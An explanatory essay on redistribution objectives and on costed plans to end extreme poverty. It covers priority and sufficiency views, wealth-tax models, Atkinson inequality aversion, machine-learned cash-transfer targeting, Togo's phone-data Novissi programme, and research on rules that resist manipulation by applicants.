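Parfit borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagines a parent with one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a city where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. A parent who maximises total benefit picks the suburb, while one who gives priority to the worse-off may pick the city.

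The units in this example are benefits rather than money. Money usually does more for poor people, so even someone who only wants the largest total benefit has a reason to send it to them. Giving priority to the worse off adds extra weight to their benefits. A planner who sets one number to cover both reasons can't tell afterwards how much of it reflects the effect of money and how much reflects a moral choice.

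Sufficiency is the view that everyone should have enough and that inequality above that threshold doesn't matter. A system with this objective would have no reason to take from a millionaire to pay someone who is comfortable. It would also need less information, because it would have to find only the people below the threshold. An income floor would cost far less than equal wealth, since the world's poverty gap is only about 10 cents per person a day.

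It is difficult to choose the threshold and to decide how to count people below it. Maximising the number of people who have enough would again put Idris before Rosa. People above the threshold would get nothing, even if they were only a dollar above it.

### Why equality would not last

Suppose a system equalized wealth so that every adult started with $100,000. Each year a coin toss either raises a person's wealth by 30% or cuts it by 20%. After two years a quarter of people have $169,000, half have $104,000 and a quarter have $64,000, although nobody has worked harder or invested more cleverly. The gaps tend to keep widening, because a 30% gain is more money for someone who has already been lucky.

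*From Gravity to Confinement* (Frøseth, 2026) analyses a continuous version of this process. With the paper's example of 30% yearly volatility, its formulas give a Gini that rises from 0 to about 0.50 in ten years and 0.75 in thirty, if nobody enters or leaves the population. That volatility is closer to that of a single company's shares than to that of a diversified portfolio, but halving it still gives a Gini of about 0.44 after thirty years.

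A flat wealth tax would not prevent this. If everyone loses 2% of their wealth, everyone's share of the total stays the same, and so does the Gini. The government has to give the revenue to poorer people or charge richer people a higher rate. In Frøseth's model, holding the Gini at 0.50 means making a fortune ten times the reference level grow about 11 percentage points a year more slowly than wealth at the reference level. Keeping the Gini at exactly zero would take an infinitely steep tax. An AI system with equal wealth as its objective would therefore never finish redistributing wealth, and it would need permanent authority to do so.

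Real returns are also less fair than a coin toss. Norwegian records that Frøseth cites show an 18-percentage-point gap in returns between people near the top and people near the bottom of the wealth distribution. Worldwide, billionaires' wealth has grown by about 8% a year since 1995, and that of the poorest half of adults by 3.4%, according to the World Inequality Lab. The wealth of the richest tenth as a whole grew slightly more slowly than that of the poorest half, at 2.9% a year, so wealth has become concentrated mainly at the very top.

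### When a higher tax stops helping

A tax can slow the growth of wealth as well as redistribute it. *Growth versus equity in a stochastic multiplicative wealth model* (dos Santos, 2026) adds this effect to a similar model. In each round, everyone's wealth grows by a random amount that averages 5% without a tax. The government then takes the same fraction from everyone and splits the revenue equally. Each percentage point of tax lowers average growth by a fixed amount.

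If that amount is 1.2 points, the Gini falls until the tax reaches about 56% a round, and then it rises. At high rates the average return is so low that luck determines most of what people end up with, and equal sharing can't offset the resulting inequality. This pattern is called an "inequality Laffer curve," after the Laffer curve, which shows that raising a tax rate eventually reduces revenue.

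This is a poor guide to when a real tax would backfire, because average wealth is shrinking by about 62% a round at the turning point. Dos Santos says the turning point appears once each point of tax reduces growth by 0.37 points, but the threshold calculated from the paper's own equation is 1.05. The same equation implies that, however strong the disincentive, wealth is already shrinking by at least 30% a round before inequality starts to rise. Any government would stop long before then. But an AI system whose only objective was a low Gini would keep raising the tax to 56%, because average wealth isn't part of its score.

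Even much smaller taxes can reduce how much wealth people accumulate. Frøseth cites a study of Denmark, which cut its marginal wealth-tax rate by 1.2 percentage points in 1989. Eight years later, moderately wealthy households had about 20% more wealth than they would have had without the cut. The tax they no longer paid accounts for at most about half of the difference.

### Choosing how much inequality matters

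To weigh equality against growth, dos Santos uses a measure named after the economist Anthony Atkinson. It is the amount that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution:

(average of *w*^(1−*ε*))^(1/(1−*ε*))

Here *w* is each person's wealth and *ε* is inequality aversion, a number the planner chooses. When *ε* is 0, the measure is ordinary average wealth. When *ε* is 1, it is the geometric mean, which ranks distributions the same way as the sum of the logarithms of wealth. As *ε* grows without limit, only the poorest person counts. An extra dollar for someone with half as much wealth counts 2^*ε* times as much, which is twice as much when *ε* is 1 and four times as much when *ε* is 2.

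The five people who own $100,000 between them have an average of $20,000 each. With *ε* at 1, it would be just as good if each of them had $14,300, which is 28% less than the average. That percentage is the Atkinson index of inequality.

Suppose a government taxes all five at the same rate and splits the revenue equally, and every 25 points of tax cuts their total wealth by $10,000. These are the results in thousands of dollars:

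| Tax rate | Four poorer people, each | Richest person | Measure with *ε* = 0 | Measure with *ε* = 1 | Measure with *ε* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 14.3 | 12.0 |
| 25% | 11.25 | 45.0 | 18.0 | 14.8 | 13.2 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 32.0 | 16.0 | 14.6 | 13.7 |
| 75% | 12.25 | 21.0 | 14.0 | 13.6 | 13.4 |
| 100% | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The best of these rates is 0% if *ε* is 0, 25% if it is 1 and 50% if it is 2. Someone who cares only about the poorest would choose 75%. A system that minimised the Gini would choose 100%, which leaves all five people worse off than they would be at 75%. Each of the five rates is best under one of these objectives, even though the people and the costs are the same, so more data would not let an AI system find the right rate without being told how much inequality matters.

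It would also need a time horizon. Lowering growth from 5% to 4% a year makes little difference at first, but after 50 years average wealth is 38% lower. A planner who looks further ahead will therefore prefer a lower tax, even with the same aversion to inequality.

A system that simply minimises the Atkinson index can go wrong in the same way as one that minimises the Gini. Destroying $50,000 of the richest person's wealth brings the index to zero. But the index is calculated using the equal amount per person that would give the same social welfare as the actual distribution, and that amount falls from $14,300 to $10,000. A system that maximises this amount would therefore not be rewarded for destroying wealth this way.

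### Equal health

A government can transfer wealth directly from one person to another, but it can redistribute health only through things that help people stay healthy, such as money, medicines and nurses. Raising Nigeria's life expectancy from 54.6 years to Japan's 84.0 would require clean water, vaccines, safer childbirth, better food and staffed hospitals. Many of these take years to put in place, however large the budget.

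Equal spending wouldn't produce equal health, because some people need far more care than others. Some gaps would remain at any level of spending, since women outlive men in nearly every country and some children are born with conditions that no treatment can cure. A system designed to equalize lifespans could spend its whole budget on a few patients with incurable conditions for very small gains. Deontic egalitarians, as Parfit describes them, see no injustice in a difference that nobody can change, but the system's objective will count that difference unless its designers exclude it.

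Harming people who are better off also counts as progress toward an equality target. Closing Japanese hospitals until life expectancy there fell by ten years would narrow the gap with Nigeria as much as adding ten years in Nigeria would, and it would be much easier. Taking money from the rich at least provides money to give away. Closing the hospitals could free Japanese doctors to work in Nigeria, but the gap would narrow even if they didn't go.

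A rule that nobody may lose a treatment they already have would prevent the worst of this, but the system would still have a reason to block new treatments. Suppose a vaccine added three years to life expectancy in Nigeria and four in Japan. Both countries would be better off, but the gap between them would grow by a year, so the system would count the vaccine as a setback.

Giving priority to people with the shortest lives avoids both problems, because an extra year of life always has some value, but it doesn't settle how much more a year should count for them. If a health budget could add two years to the average life in Nigeria or three in Japan, applying the Atkinson formula to life expectancy would favour Japan with *ε* at 0.5 and Nigeria with *ε* at 1.

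A sufficiency target might be for everyone to live to at least 70. Help would then go to people likely to die before that age, but not to a 75-year-old with a treatable illness.

Designers would also have to decide whose lives to compare. If the target used national averages, a system could narrow the gap between countries by treating Nigerians who live near good hospitals, since they are the easiest to reach, without improving health in villages that have no clinic.

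## A costed plan to end extreme poverty with cash transfers

Ending extreme poverty would take far less money than making wealth equal. If governments knew what every poor person lived on, they could pay each one the difference between that and the poverty line. With the line at $2.15 a day, this would cost about 0.08% of the world's output each year. Nobody has that information, so *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of nearly ending extreme poverty using facts that officials can check. Neural networks would set each household's payment based on traits such as its size, roof and livestock. Cutting the world's poverty rate to 1% this way would cost $318 billion a year, or 0.3% of world output.

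A September 2026 revision of *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* adds surveys from more countries and lowers the estimate to $304 billion. Both versions mainly use the World Bank's old poverty line of $2.15 a day, and their plans would still leave 1% of the world, about 80 million people, in extreme poverty.

### Setting payments without knowing incomes

Statistical agencies measure what people consume, but a typical survey covers only 0.001% to 0.01% of a country's population. Surveying everyone in the same detail would be very expensive, and people would have a reason to understate their consumption if their answers determined their payments. A government therefore knows both the traits and the consumption of a few thousand households, but for everyone else it can hope to learn only their traits.

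Let *X* stand for a household's traits, *Y* for its consumption per person per day, and *t*(*X*) for its daily transfer per person. The government has to choose the rule *t* that

minimises E[*L*(*Y* + *t*(*X*))], subject to E[*t*(*X*)] ≤ *B* and *t*(*x*) ≥ 0 for every *x*.

E is the average over the population, *B* is the budget per person, and *L* is the loss, a formula for how bad it is to live on a given amount. If *c* is the poverty line, the loss for the poverty rate is 1 for anyone below the line and 0 for everyone else. The loss for the poverty gap is the shortfall *c* − *y* for anyone below the line and 0 for everyone else.

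This government doesn't know everyone's income, so it must pay the same amount to any two households with the same traits, even if one is much poorer. The formula also assumes that each dollar given to a household raises its consumption by exactly a dollar.

### Five people and 90 cents

With perfect information, who gets the money depends on the choice of loss function, as it did for Rosa and Idris. Suppose five people live on $0.50, $1.00, $1.60, $1.90 and $2.05 a day, and the government has $0.90 a day to give them.

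| | Consumption afterwards | Poverty rate | Average gap | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | $0.50, $1.00, $1.60, $1.90, $2.05 | 100% | $0.74 | 0.88 |
| Lift the three richest to the line | $0.50, $1.00, $2.15, $2.15, $2.15 | 40% | $0.56 | 0.81 |
| Raise the two poorest | $1.20, $1.20, $1.60, $1.90, $2.05 | 100% | $0.56 | 0.44 |

The three richest need 55, 25 and 10 cents to reach the line, which uses up the budget. A system that minimises the poverty rate will pay them and give the two poorest nothing. A system that minimises the squared gap will give 70 cents to the poorest person and 20 cents to the next, so that both live on $1.20. The plain gap is the same either way, so a system that minimises it might produce either division or something in between.

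### How uncertainty favours the worse-off

The plain gap stops being indifferent once the government has to guess who is poor. A little extra money reduces the gap only if the person receiving it is still below the line, so its expected effect depends on how likely that is. The best use of the next dollar is to give it to whichever group of similar-looking households is most likely still to be poor. Continuing in this way leaves every group that gets money with the same share of its members below the line. If that share is *λ*, the payment is

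*t*(*x*) = *c* − *q*(*x*), or zero if that is negative,

where *q*(*x*) is the level of consumption that a fraction *λ* of households with traits *x* fall below.

For example, suppose half of a country's people live under thatched roofs and half under metal ones. Consumption is spread evenly from $0.50 to $2.50 a day among those under thatch and from $1.50 to $3.50 among those under metal. The government wants to reduce the poverty rate to 1%.

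| | Thatched roof | Metal roof |
|---|---|---|
| Share below $2.15 before transfers | 82.5% | 32.5% |
| Average poverty gap | $0.68 | $0.11 |
| Level that 1% fall below | $0.52 | $1.52 |
| Payment to each person | $1.63 | $0.63 |

The payments average $1.13 per person, while the poverty gap averages $0.39. The plan costs almost three times the gap because a thatched-roof household living on $2.40 gets the same $1.63 as one living on $0.52.

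A standard proxy means test would predict average consumption of $1.50 for households with thatch roofs and $2.50 for those with metal roofs. Paying only households with predictions below the poverty line would miss 28% of the poor. Real tests often do worse. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) cites an average exclusion error of 72% for a basic test across nine African countries. It also warns against treating estimates as exact when setting the size of payments, because errors in the estimates then become errors in the payments.

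Under the gap-minimising rule, Rosa, who is poor but has a metal roof, would at least get the payment for people with metal roofs, though she might still be poor afterwards. The people who stay poor under the plan are mostly those who look much better off than they are.

### Two theorems about fairness

Sahoo and colleagues call a policy "weakly equitable" if, whenever the budget grows, a worse-off group gets at least as much of the extra money as a better-off one. They judge which group is worse off after counting any transfers the groups already receive. One group counts as worse off than another only if, for every level of consumption, at least as many of its members fall below that level.

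Their first theorem is that for any loss that is not convex and meets some technical conditions, there is a population in which the best policy is not weakly equitable. With a convex loss, an extra dollar does at least as much good for a poorer person as for a richer one. The poverty rate isn't convex, because a dime for someone on $2.05 lowers it while a dime for someone on $0.50 leaves it unchanged.

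In their second theorem, the researchers prove that when the proxies are imperfect, minimising the poverty gap, the squared gap or any of a wide range of other convex losses always produces a weakly equitable policy. They also prove that minimising the poverty gap makes the poverty rate in the worst-off visible group as low as the budget allows.

Even under the first theorem, a system told to minimise the poverty rate won't always neglect the poorest. In the December version, Sahoo and colleagues describe a case in which minimising the rate and minimising the poverty gap lead to identical payments. Every group's consumption must follow the same pattern, shifted up or down, with more people at each higher level of consumption up to the poverty line. A government could get a fair policy this way, but it would be relying on its population's consumption being distributed like this.

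### Learning the payments from surveys

The December version uses household surveys from 23 countries where half of the world's extreme poor live, and the revision covers 34 countries and 76%. The researchers chose countries that matter most for global poverty and whose surveys were likely to include at least 1,000 poor households. They left out Afghanistan, Somalia and South Sudan because they couldn't find reliable figures for converting the currencies.

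The researchers took 40 to 420 traits from each survey, including schooling, appliances, farm animals and distance to a market. They excluded income, fertiliser use and mobile phone ownership, which officials would struggle to verify, as well as ethnicity, caste and religion.

The researchers then trained a neural network to estimate the consumption level that a given fraction of similar households fall below. For a fraction of 10%, they set a training penalty of 0.9 for every dollar the estimate was too high and 0.1 for every dollar it was too low, which pushes the estimates down until only about one household in ten falls below them. They trained networks for a range of fractions and chose the fraction whose payments came closest to using up the budget.

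The researchers trained the networks on 60% of each survey's households and kept the other 40% for testing. For the test households, they set payments from the traits alone, then compared them with actual consumption. They wrote down most of the procedure in advance so they couldn't adjust it until the results looked good. Malawi was the exception, because they used its survey to try out different methods. The plan's savings there are among the smallest in the sample, so trying out methods on that survey probably didn't inflate the results.

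### What it would cost

| | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 23 | 34 |
| Yearly cost of cutting poverty to 1% in each | $170 billion | $211 billion |
| Cost compared with the reduction in the poverty gap | 5.5 times | 4.0 times |
| Cost compared with a universal basic income | 19% | 19% |
| Yearly cost with one payment size per country | $243 billion | about $293 billion |
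| Yearly cost of cutting world poverty to 1% | $318 billion | $304 billion |

The universal basic income in this comparison pays everyone $2.15 a day, whether or not they are poor. The plan is much cheaper, but in the newer version only a quarter of its money goes towards closing the poverty gap. The rest goes to people who aren't poor or lifts poor people above the line. The share that closes the gap was 18% in December, and it has probably risen because the new countries include some very poor ones, such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where few people would receive money they don't need.

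Money that goes to people above the poverty line can still help, since many of them are only slightly above it. To check this, the researchers also trained a system to maximise the average logarithm of consumption, which counts gains at every level. With the same budgets, the gap-minimising policy scored within 1% of that system on this measure.

Minimising the gap was also at least as cheap a way to cut the poverty rate as minimising the rate itself. A policy that truly minimised the rate could never do worse on it, but a real system has to work from estimates. To minimise the rate, it must estimate how many people are at each distance below the line, which is harder to learn than the levels needed to minimise the gap. A government therefore gives up nothing today by choosing the fairer objective. With much better data, minimising the rate might become the cheaper way to hit a poverty-rate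 target, because the system would be better at finding people just below the line.

The size of the payments can matter more than the method for choosing who gets them. In the 2026 revision, an ordinary proxy means test did about as well as a neural network limited to one payment size, as long as the researchers used the data to set that size. When they set it at 20% of poor people's average consumption, a typical level for existing programmes, no budget could cut poverty very far.

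Across the sample, the targeted plan costs 57% as much as paying everyone in a country the same amount, set separately for each country. But targeting saves little in some of the poorest countries, where nearly everyone is poor. A government there might reasonably prefer equal payments, which are easier to explain and leave nobody out by mistake.

Using cheaper data to set payments would raise the cost of the transfers. Setting them only by region and by whether people live in a town or the countryside would cost 45% more than using household traits. In Togo, relying on satellite images alone would make the transfers cost 18% more, though adding the images to the household data would save 6%. Togo has also used mobile phone records to find poor people.

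### Old surveys and missing people

The revision gives its $211 billion cost estimate a margin of error of about $4 billion either way, but that margin covers only the chance of having drawn different test households. It leaves out larger uncertainties, such as the age of the surveys. Timor-Leste's dates from 2007, Sudan's from 2009 and South Africa's from 2010, so for those countries the plan estimates what reducing poverty would have cost in those years.

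A government that ran the plan would need new surveys regularly. Households often move across the poverty line from one year to the next, and a trait that once signalled wealth may stop doing so.

The surveys also undercount refugees and other displaced people, especially those in camps. Nigeria's figures leave out the state of Borno, and Ethiopia's leave out Tigray, both of which have seen severe conflict. Paying every refugee and internally displaced person the full $2.15 a day would raise the global cost from 0.28% to 0.32% of world output. That is a small increase, but a system trained on these surveys would have very little data on how poor these people are.

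The choice of poverty line matters more. Using the World Bank's current line of $3 raises the cost in the 34 countries by 64%, to $347 billion. If the global cost rose by the same proportion, it would be about $500 billion.

### Who would pay

Some governments could afford the plan easily, while others could not pay for it with their entire budget.

| Country | Poverty rate | Yearly cost | Share of national output | Share of government revenue |
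|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2.3% | $15.8 billion | 0.5% | 2% |
| Nigeria | 30.9% | $29.5 billion | 6% | 68% |
| Togo | 28.4% | $1.5 billion | 18% | 97% |
| Malawi | 70.1% | $4.3 billion | 32% | 219% |
| DR Congo | 84.1% | $31.6 billion | 55% | 588% |

The transfers would cost an average of 16% of national output across the 34 countries, so much of the money would have to come from abroad. The global cost is 1.7 times what the main donor countries gave in official aid in 2025. The estimate assumes that existing programmes continue, so if donors paid for all of it, aid would have to rise to about 2.7 times its 2025 level, and it is currently falling.

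In *What a Moonshot to End Extreme Poverty Would Cost*, Levitt (2026) reports that Niehaus, one of the researchers, tells people to give 0.3% of their income, which is $135 a year for an American earning $45,000. That rate is enough only if everyone in the world gives it, including people in the countries that would receive the money. If only people in OECD countries gave, they would need to give 0.47%, or about $210 on the same salary. Niehaus also co-founded GiveDirectly, so he has long favoured giving people cash.

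Polling suggests that people would accept spending this much. The revision reports some results from a survey that Banerjee, Duflo and Greenstone conducted in early 2026 of 14,150 people in 18 countries. In the nine OECD countries, 73.5% supported giving 0.5% of rich countries' output to the governments of poor countries, and 70.7% supported giving it directly to people there. Asked to suppose that extreme poverty would end if everyone in rich countries gave 0.5% of their income, 59.5% said they would give that share themselves. Survey respondents don't have to follow through, though, and donor governments have been cutting aid.

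An endowment could replace the yearly appeals. To pay out $304 billion every year, it would need about $6.1 trillion, assuming it earned 5% a year after inflation. That is 1.2% of the private wealth that UBS counts, and equalising wealth would mean moving about 60 times as much. The plan's yearly cost might fall over time as recipients invest some of the money and economies grow, but growth alone would probably not lower it quickly. Using another set of poverty forecasts, the researchers found that the plan would cost only 17% less in 2030 than in 2023.

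### Prices and exchange rates

Large transfers could push up local prices, so that each payment buys less, but the evidence so far is encouraging. Knight (2026), in *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy in Rural Malawi*, reports the economist Dennis Egger's finding that each dollar GiveDirectly hands out generates about $2.50 of local economic activity over 30 months, while prices rise only marginally. GiveDirectly is now spending $198 million in two districts of Malawi, where up to 230,000 adults will get roughly $700 each. One village has bought its first refrigerator, and residents are selling chilled water.

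The plan would spend $4.3 billion a year in Malawi, more than 20 times the total cost of that programme. When a few districts receive cash, traders can bring in goods from the rest of the country. If the whole country received cash at once, more of the goods would have to come from abroad.

Foreign money also has to be exchanged for local currency before most people can spend it. When donors buy a lot of a currency, its price tends to rise, so each donated dollar buys less of it and the country's exports become more expensive. One study that Sahoo and colleagues cite found that an inflow worth 0.09% of a country's output raised the value of its currency by 1% within days, and the effect only partly faded over the next year. Another found a much weaker effect, with a purchase worth 1% of output raising the currency's value by 1.4% to 1.7%. Even the weaker estimate would imply a rise of more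 than 20% if it still held for inflows of 16% of output, which nobody has tested. Recipients would offset some of this rise by buying imported goods.

Official exchange rates can also distort cost estimates, so the revision uses rates meant to reflect what currencies actually trade for. The plan would cost more than three times as much in Sudan at the official rate.

The researchers' estimates exclude all these effects and any change in how much people work. Excluding changes in work probably makes the plan look more expensive than it would be. The abstract of a review of 115 studies, reproduced by Knight (2026) in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, lists higher income and more work among the effects of unconditional cash.

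### Finding and paying people

Administration would be cheap compared with the transfers. Existing national registers have cost about $1 to $3 per household to set up, and payment companies typically charge up to 3% of the amount sent. For Togo, the researchers allow $7.93 per household for a questionnaire, or $16 million in total, which would save $272 million in transfers compared with relying on satellite images. At 3%, fees for sending Togo's $1.5 billion would be $45 million, more than the cost of working out whom to pay.

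In practice, registers are often incomplete, and no formula can assess a household that isn't on the register. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) gives a higher median survey cost of $13 per household, adjusted for local prices, and points out that agencies have to choose between collecting data and making payments. An agency with a small fixed budget may feel that every questionnaire takes money from someone poor, even if better data would pay for itself.

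People might also change or hide the traits that determine their payments. The researchers chose traits that officials can check, and they cite an Indonesian study that found little sign that eligibility rules changed what people bought. But payments this large would give people a stronger reason to hide possessions such as a radio or a goat.

### Whether the poorest gain most

The plan assumes that each dollar transferred raises any recipient's consumption by a dollar, so the choice between helping the poorest and helping those who would gain most never arises. In practice, one family may be able to start a profitable business with the money while another can't.

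*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) examines this choice using a charity's cash transfers in Kenya. The researchers used machine learning to predict how poor each household would be without the money and how much the money would improve its situation. The poorest households were not always those that would benefit most, and the gains in income and consumption were somewhat larger for households that would otherwise have been less poor. The researchers concluded that choosing recipients only by how poor they are makes sense in this setting only if the planner is extremely redistributive. The study covers one programme in one country, and its 2022 version warns that simpler prediction methods could have led to a different conclusion.

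Suppose a transfer could raise either one person's consumption from $1.00 to $1.30 a day or another's from $1.50 to $2.10. A planner who maximizes the sum of the logarithms of consumption, which corresponds to an inequality aversion of *ε* = 1 in Atkinson's formula, would choose the second person. With *ε* = 2, the planner would choose the first.

The poverty gap also favours the second person, because it falls by 60 cents instead of 30. The theorem that minimising the gap favours the worse-off holds only if a dollar does the same for everyone, so it fails once an AI system learns to predict who will make the most of the money. In this example the squared gap still favours the poorer person, but it would also favour the second person if their advantage were large enough and they started further below the line.

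## Togo: finding poor people from mobile phone records

The plan to end extreme poverty depends on officials knowing about each household's roof, toilet and livestock. When the pandemic reached Togo in March 2020, the government lacked this information for most of the country's 8 million people. It had no register of the poor, and its last census, in 2011, had not asked about wealth. By the end of the year, it was using people's phone use to decide who got emergency cash in rural areas. Among phone users in the poorest parts of the country, this method missed 53% of the poorest people, while choosing by area alone would have missed at least 61%.

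### From a call record to a payment

The cash programme, Novissi ("solidarity" in Ewé), started in April 2020 in and around the capital, Lomé. To decide who was eligible, the government used the best list it had, a voter register that gave people's home area and occupation. Voters with informal jobs, such as hairdressers and taxi drivers, could sign up from any mobile phone, and about 510,000 people received money. Women got $22.50 a month and men $20, for three months.

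The government then worked with GiveDirectly and a group of academics to reach poor people in the countryside. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe and evaluate the system in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, so the main evidence on its accuracy comes from people who helped design it. The government wanted to pay the poorest people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. It had enough money for 29% of those who registered.

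Satellite images helped pick the cantons. *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* (Smythe and Blumenstock, 2022) describes how researchers train a model on images of places paired with survey data on their wealth, then use it to estimate wealth in places without surveys. The model for Togo was trained on surveys in neighbouring countries and estimated wealth for every square of 2.4 by 2.4 kilometres. The team averaged these estimates within each canton, weighting them by population. The averages had a correlation of 0.57 with what households in each canton reported consuming (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship).

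To rank people within the cantons, the researchers used records from Togo's two phone companies. Each call record included both numbers, the time, the length and the tower that carried the call, but not what anyone said. They also used similar records of texts, internet use and mobile money, which lets people hold and send cash by phone. The researchers replaced the phone numbers with codes and summarized each subscriber's records in between 857 and 1,042 figures, such as how many people they called, how many towers they used and how much mobile money they held.

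They also needed to know the living standards of some subscribers. In September 2020 interviewers phoned people who appeared to live in the eligible cantons and got 8,915 usable interviews. They couldn't measure consumption properly over the phone, so they estimated it with a proxy means test based on 12 facts about the household. The test explains only about 48% of the variation in consumption across Togo.

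The researchers then trained a model to predict the test's result from the phone figures. They used gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the test results. A version given only the locations of people's calls reached 0.35, so much of the model's predictive power came from geography.

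Once the model was trained, the team could score every active number in the country. The researchers had asked the people they surveyed for consent to use their phone records, but those people were a small share of the network's 5.8 million subscribers. Registration opened in November. Applicants needed a voter ID from an eligible canton, and they registered by dialling in and answering five questions. If their score was low enough, the money arrived in their mobile money account without anyone visiting them.

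### How many poor people each method would miss

Aiken and colleagues simulated paying 29% of people, chosen by various methods, and counted how many of the poorest 29% each method would leave out. They ran the simulations for the rural programme, using the phone survey, and for a hypothetical national programme, using a household survey from 2018 and 2019.

| How recipients are chosen | Exclusion error, rural programme | Exclusion error, national programme |
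|---|---|---|
| At random | 70% | 71% |
| Informal occupation, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest occupation (farm workers) | 59% | 48% |
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Proxy means test with an ideal register | not simulated | 37% |

The rule used in Lomé is worse than a lottery at finding the poorest people, but it was meant to help people whom the lockdown had stopped from working, who weren't necessarily the poorest. In the rural programme, machine learning does better than phone spending alone, which is barely better than chance. But in a national programme, paying farm workers would do slightly better than analysing everyone's phone records. The phone method is most useful where people live in similar places and do similar work,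 because rules based on location or occupation then do little to distinguish the poorest.

The ideal register would miss far fewer people, but no real register would do as well. The researchers built and tested its formula on the same survey, and such formulas become less accurate over time. For the rural figures, they used the phone survey's proxy means test to define the poorest people, so those figures show only how well each method reproduces another estimate of poverty.

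A register also costs money. The rural programme had about $26 for each person who registered. Surveying every applicant's household, at the $7.93 per questionnaire that Sahoo and colleagues allow for, could have used up to 30% of the budget. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compares algorithms with surveys and with what communities know about their own members.

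### People without phones

All these error rates leave out people who had no phone. In the 2018–2019 survey, half of rural adults owned one (71% of men and 33% of women). Ownership had probably risen by late 2020, and people could share a handset if each had their own SIM card, but Novissi could pay people only by phone.

This also limits the researchers' fairness checks. They found that the phone method was no more likely to leave out poor women by mistake than poor men, but they checked only heads of household with active phone numbers. The comparison therefore doesn't count a woman without a phone as wrongly left out, although she is probably more likely than most to need the money.

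Some people with phones also missed out. Of every 100 voters in the eligible cantons, about 40 tried to register and 29 succeeded, typically after several attempts. Registering required some reading and skill with a phone menu. The model had no score for about 27% of registrations, which came from SIM cards with no calls or texts in the earlier records. These people had probably bought a new card or used a spare one. With a fixed budget, more registrations wouldn't have led to more payments, but the programme could have chosen from more of the people it was meant for.

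### How quickly the predictions go out of date

The rural programme began within weeks of its survey, so its data were about as recent as they could be. To test the effect of a delay, Aiken and colleagues used a model and phone records that were roughly 18 months old. The share of recipients who were among the poorest fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, which is most of the phone method's 8-point advantage over picking the poorest prefectures.

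Some of the loss may come from differences between the two surveys, and the pandemic had changed many people's finances in the meantime. People also change their phone numbers, and 21% of the numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019, so old records contained nothing about them. A government using this method every year would have to keep paying for new surveys, which reduces its advantage over a register.

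### When people learn the rule

Applicants for the rural programme had little chance to game it, because the phone records used to score them ended in September, before registration opened. If the government repeated the programme, people could work out which phone habits made them look poor and adopt those habits in time for the next round.

This has happened with simpler formulas. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study of Colombia by Camacho and Conover. After local officials learned how the formula for social programmes worked, manipulation came to the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget. There were also stories of families hiding possessions and borrowing and lending children. In Indonesia, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report them by 16% in a later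 survey. Eligibility rules there barely changed what people bought, so people apparently found it easier to lie about owning a television than to go without one.

Phone records are harder to lie about, but people can change how they use their phones. Many lenders in Kenya already face this problem because they decide how much to lend by analysing data from applicants' phones. One fraudster spent months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day.

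### A rule that expects people to game it

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight test a rule that takes gaming into account from the start. Suppose a programme pays *α* + *βx*, where *x* is the number of texts someone sends in a week. A person who would normally send *x*₀ texts can send more, but the effort costs them ½*c*(*x* − *x*₀)², so each extra text is more of a nuisance than the last. They do best by sending

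*x* = *x*₀ + *β*/*c*.

If *c* were the same for everybody, everyone would add the same number of texts, and the planner could subtract that number from each count. But some people find gaming easier than others, so a high count may mean that someone is the kind of person the programme is meant to reach, or only that they find gaming easy.

An ordinary model ignores all this. If *y* is the amount the planner would like to pay, it chooses *α* and *β* to minimise the average of (*y* − *α* − *βx*₀)². The robust rule minimises the average of

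(*y* − *α* − *β*(*x*₀ + *β*/*c*))²,

which is the error after people have responded. It therefore relies less on behaviour that people can easily change, even if that behaviour was a good predictor before anyone had a reason to change it.

To use this rule, the researchers had to estimate *c*. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones and set them a new challenge each week. In some weeks people got a flat payment and carried on as usual. In others the app paid them to change one habit, for example by offering 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The estimates imply that a reward of one cent per text would add about 29 texts a week, while one cent per outgoing call would add only two calls. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming twice as easy as those at the 10th.

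The last stage tested complete rules. The app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it "guessed" from someone's phone use that they had a high income, or some other trait. The researchers randomly chose whether each person faced an ordinary rule or a robust one, and whether the rule was secret or open. In the paper's 2026 appendix, Björkegren and colleagues give an example of an open rule as people saw it: 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 more for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. People shown an open rule also got a calculator for trying out different numbers.

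The ordinary rule for income took off 0.4 cents for each text sent, while the robust rule took off only 0.1 cents. Both gave similar rewards for outgoing calls, which are harder to fake. Across all the traits, these were the typical gaps between what the app paid and what it should have paid:

| | Secret rule | Open rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

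### What secrecy and openness cost

Publishing the ordinary rule made its errors 23% larger. Publishing the robust rule instead led to errors only 9.3% larger than those of the ordinary rule when kept secret. The fairest measure of the accuracy lost by publishing may be the increase in the robust rule's own errors, from $3.71 to $4.13, or about 11%.

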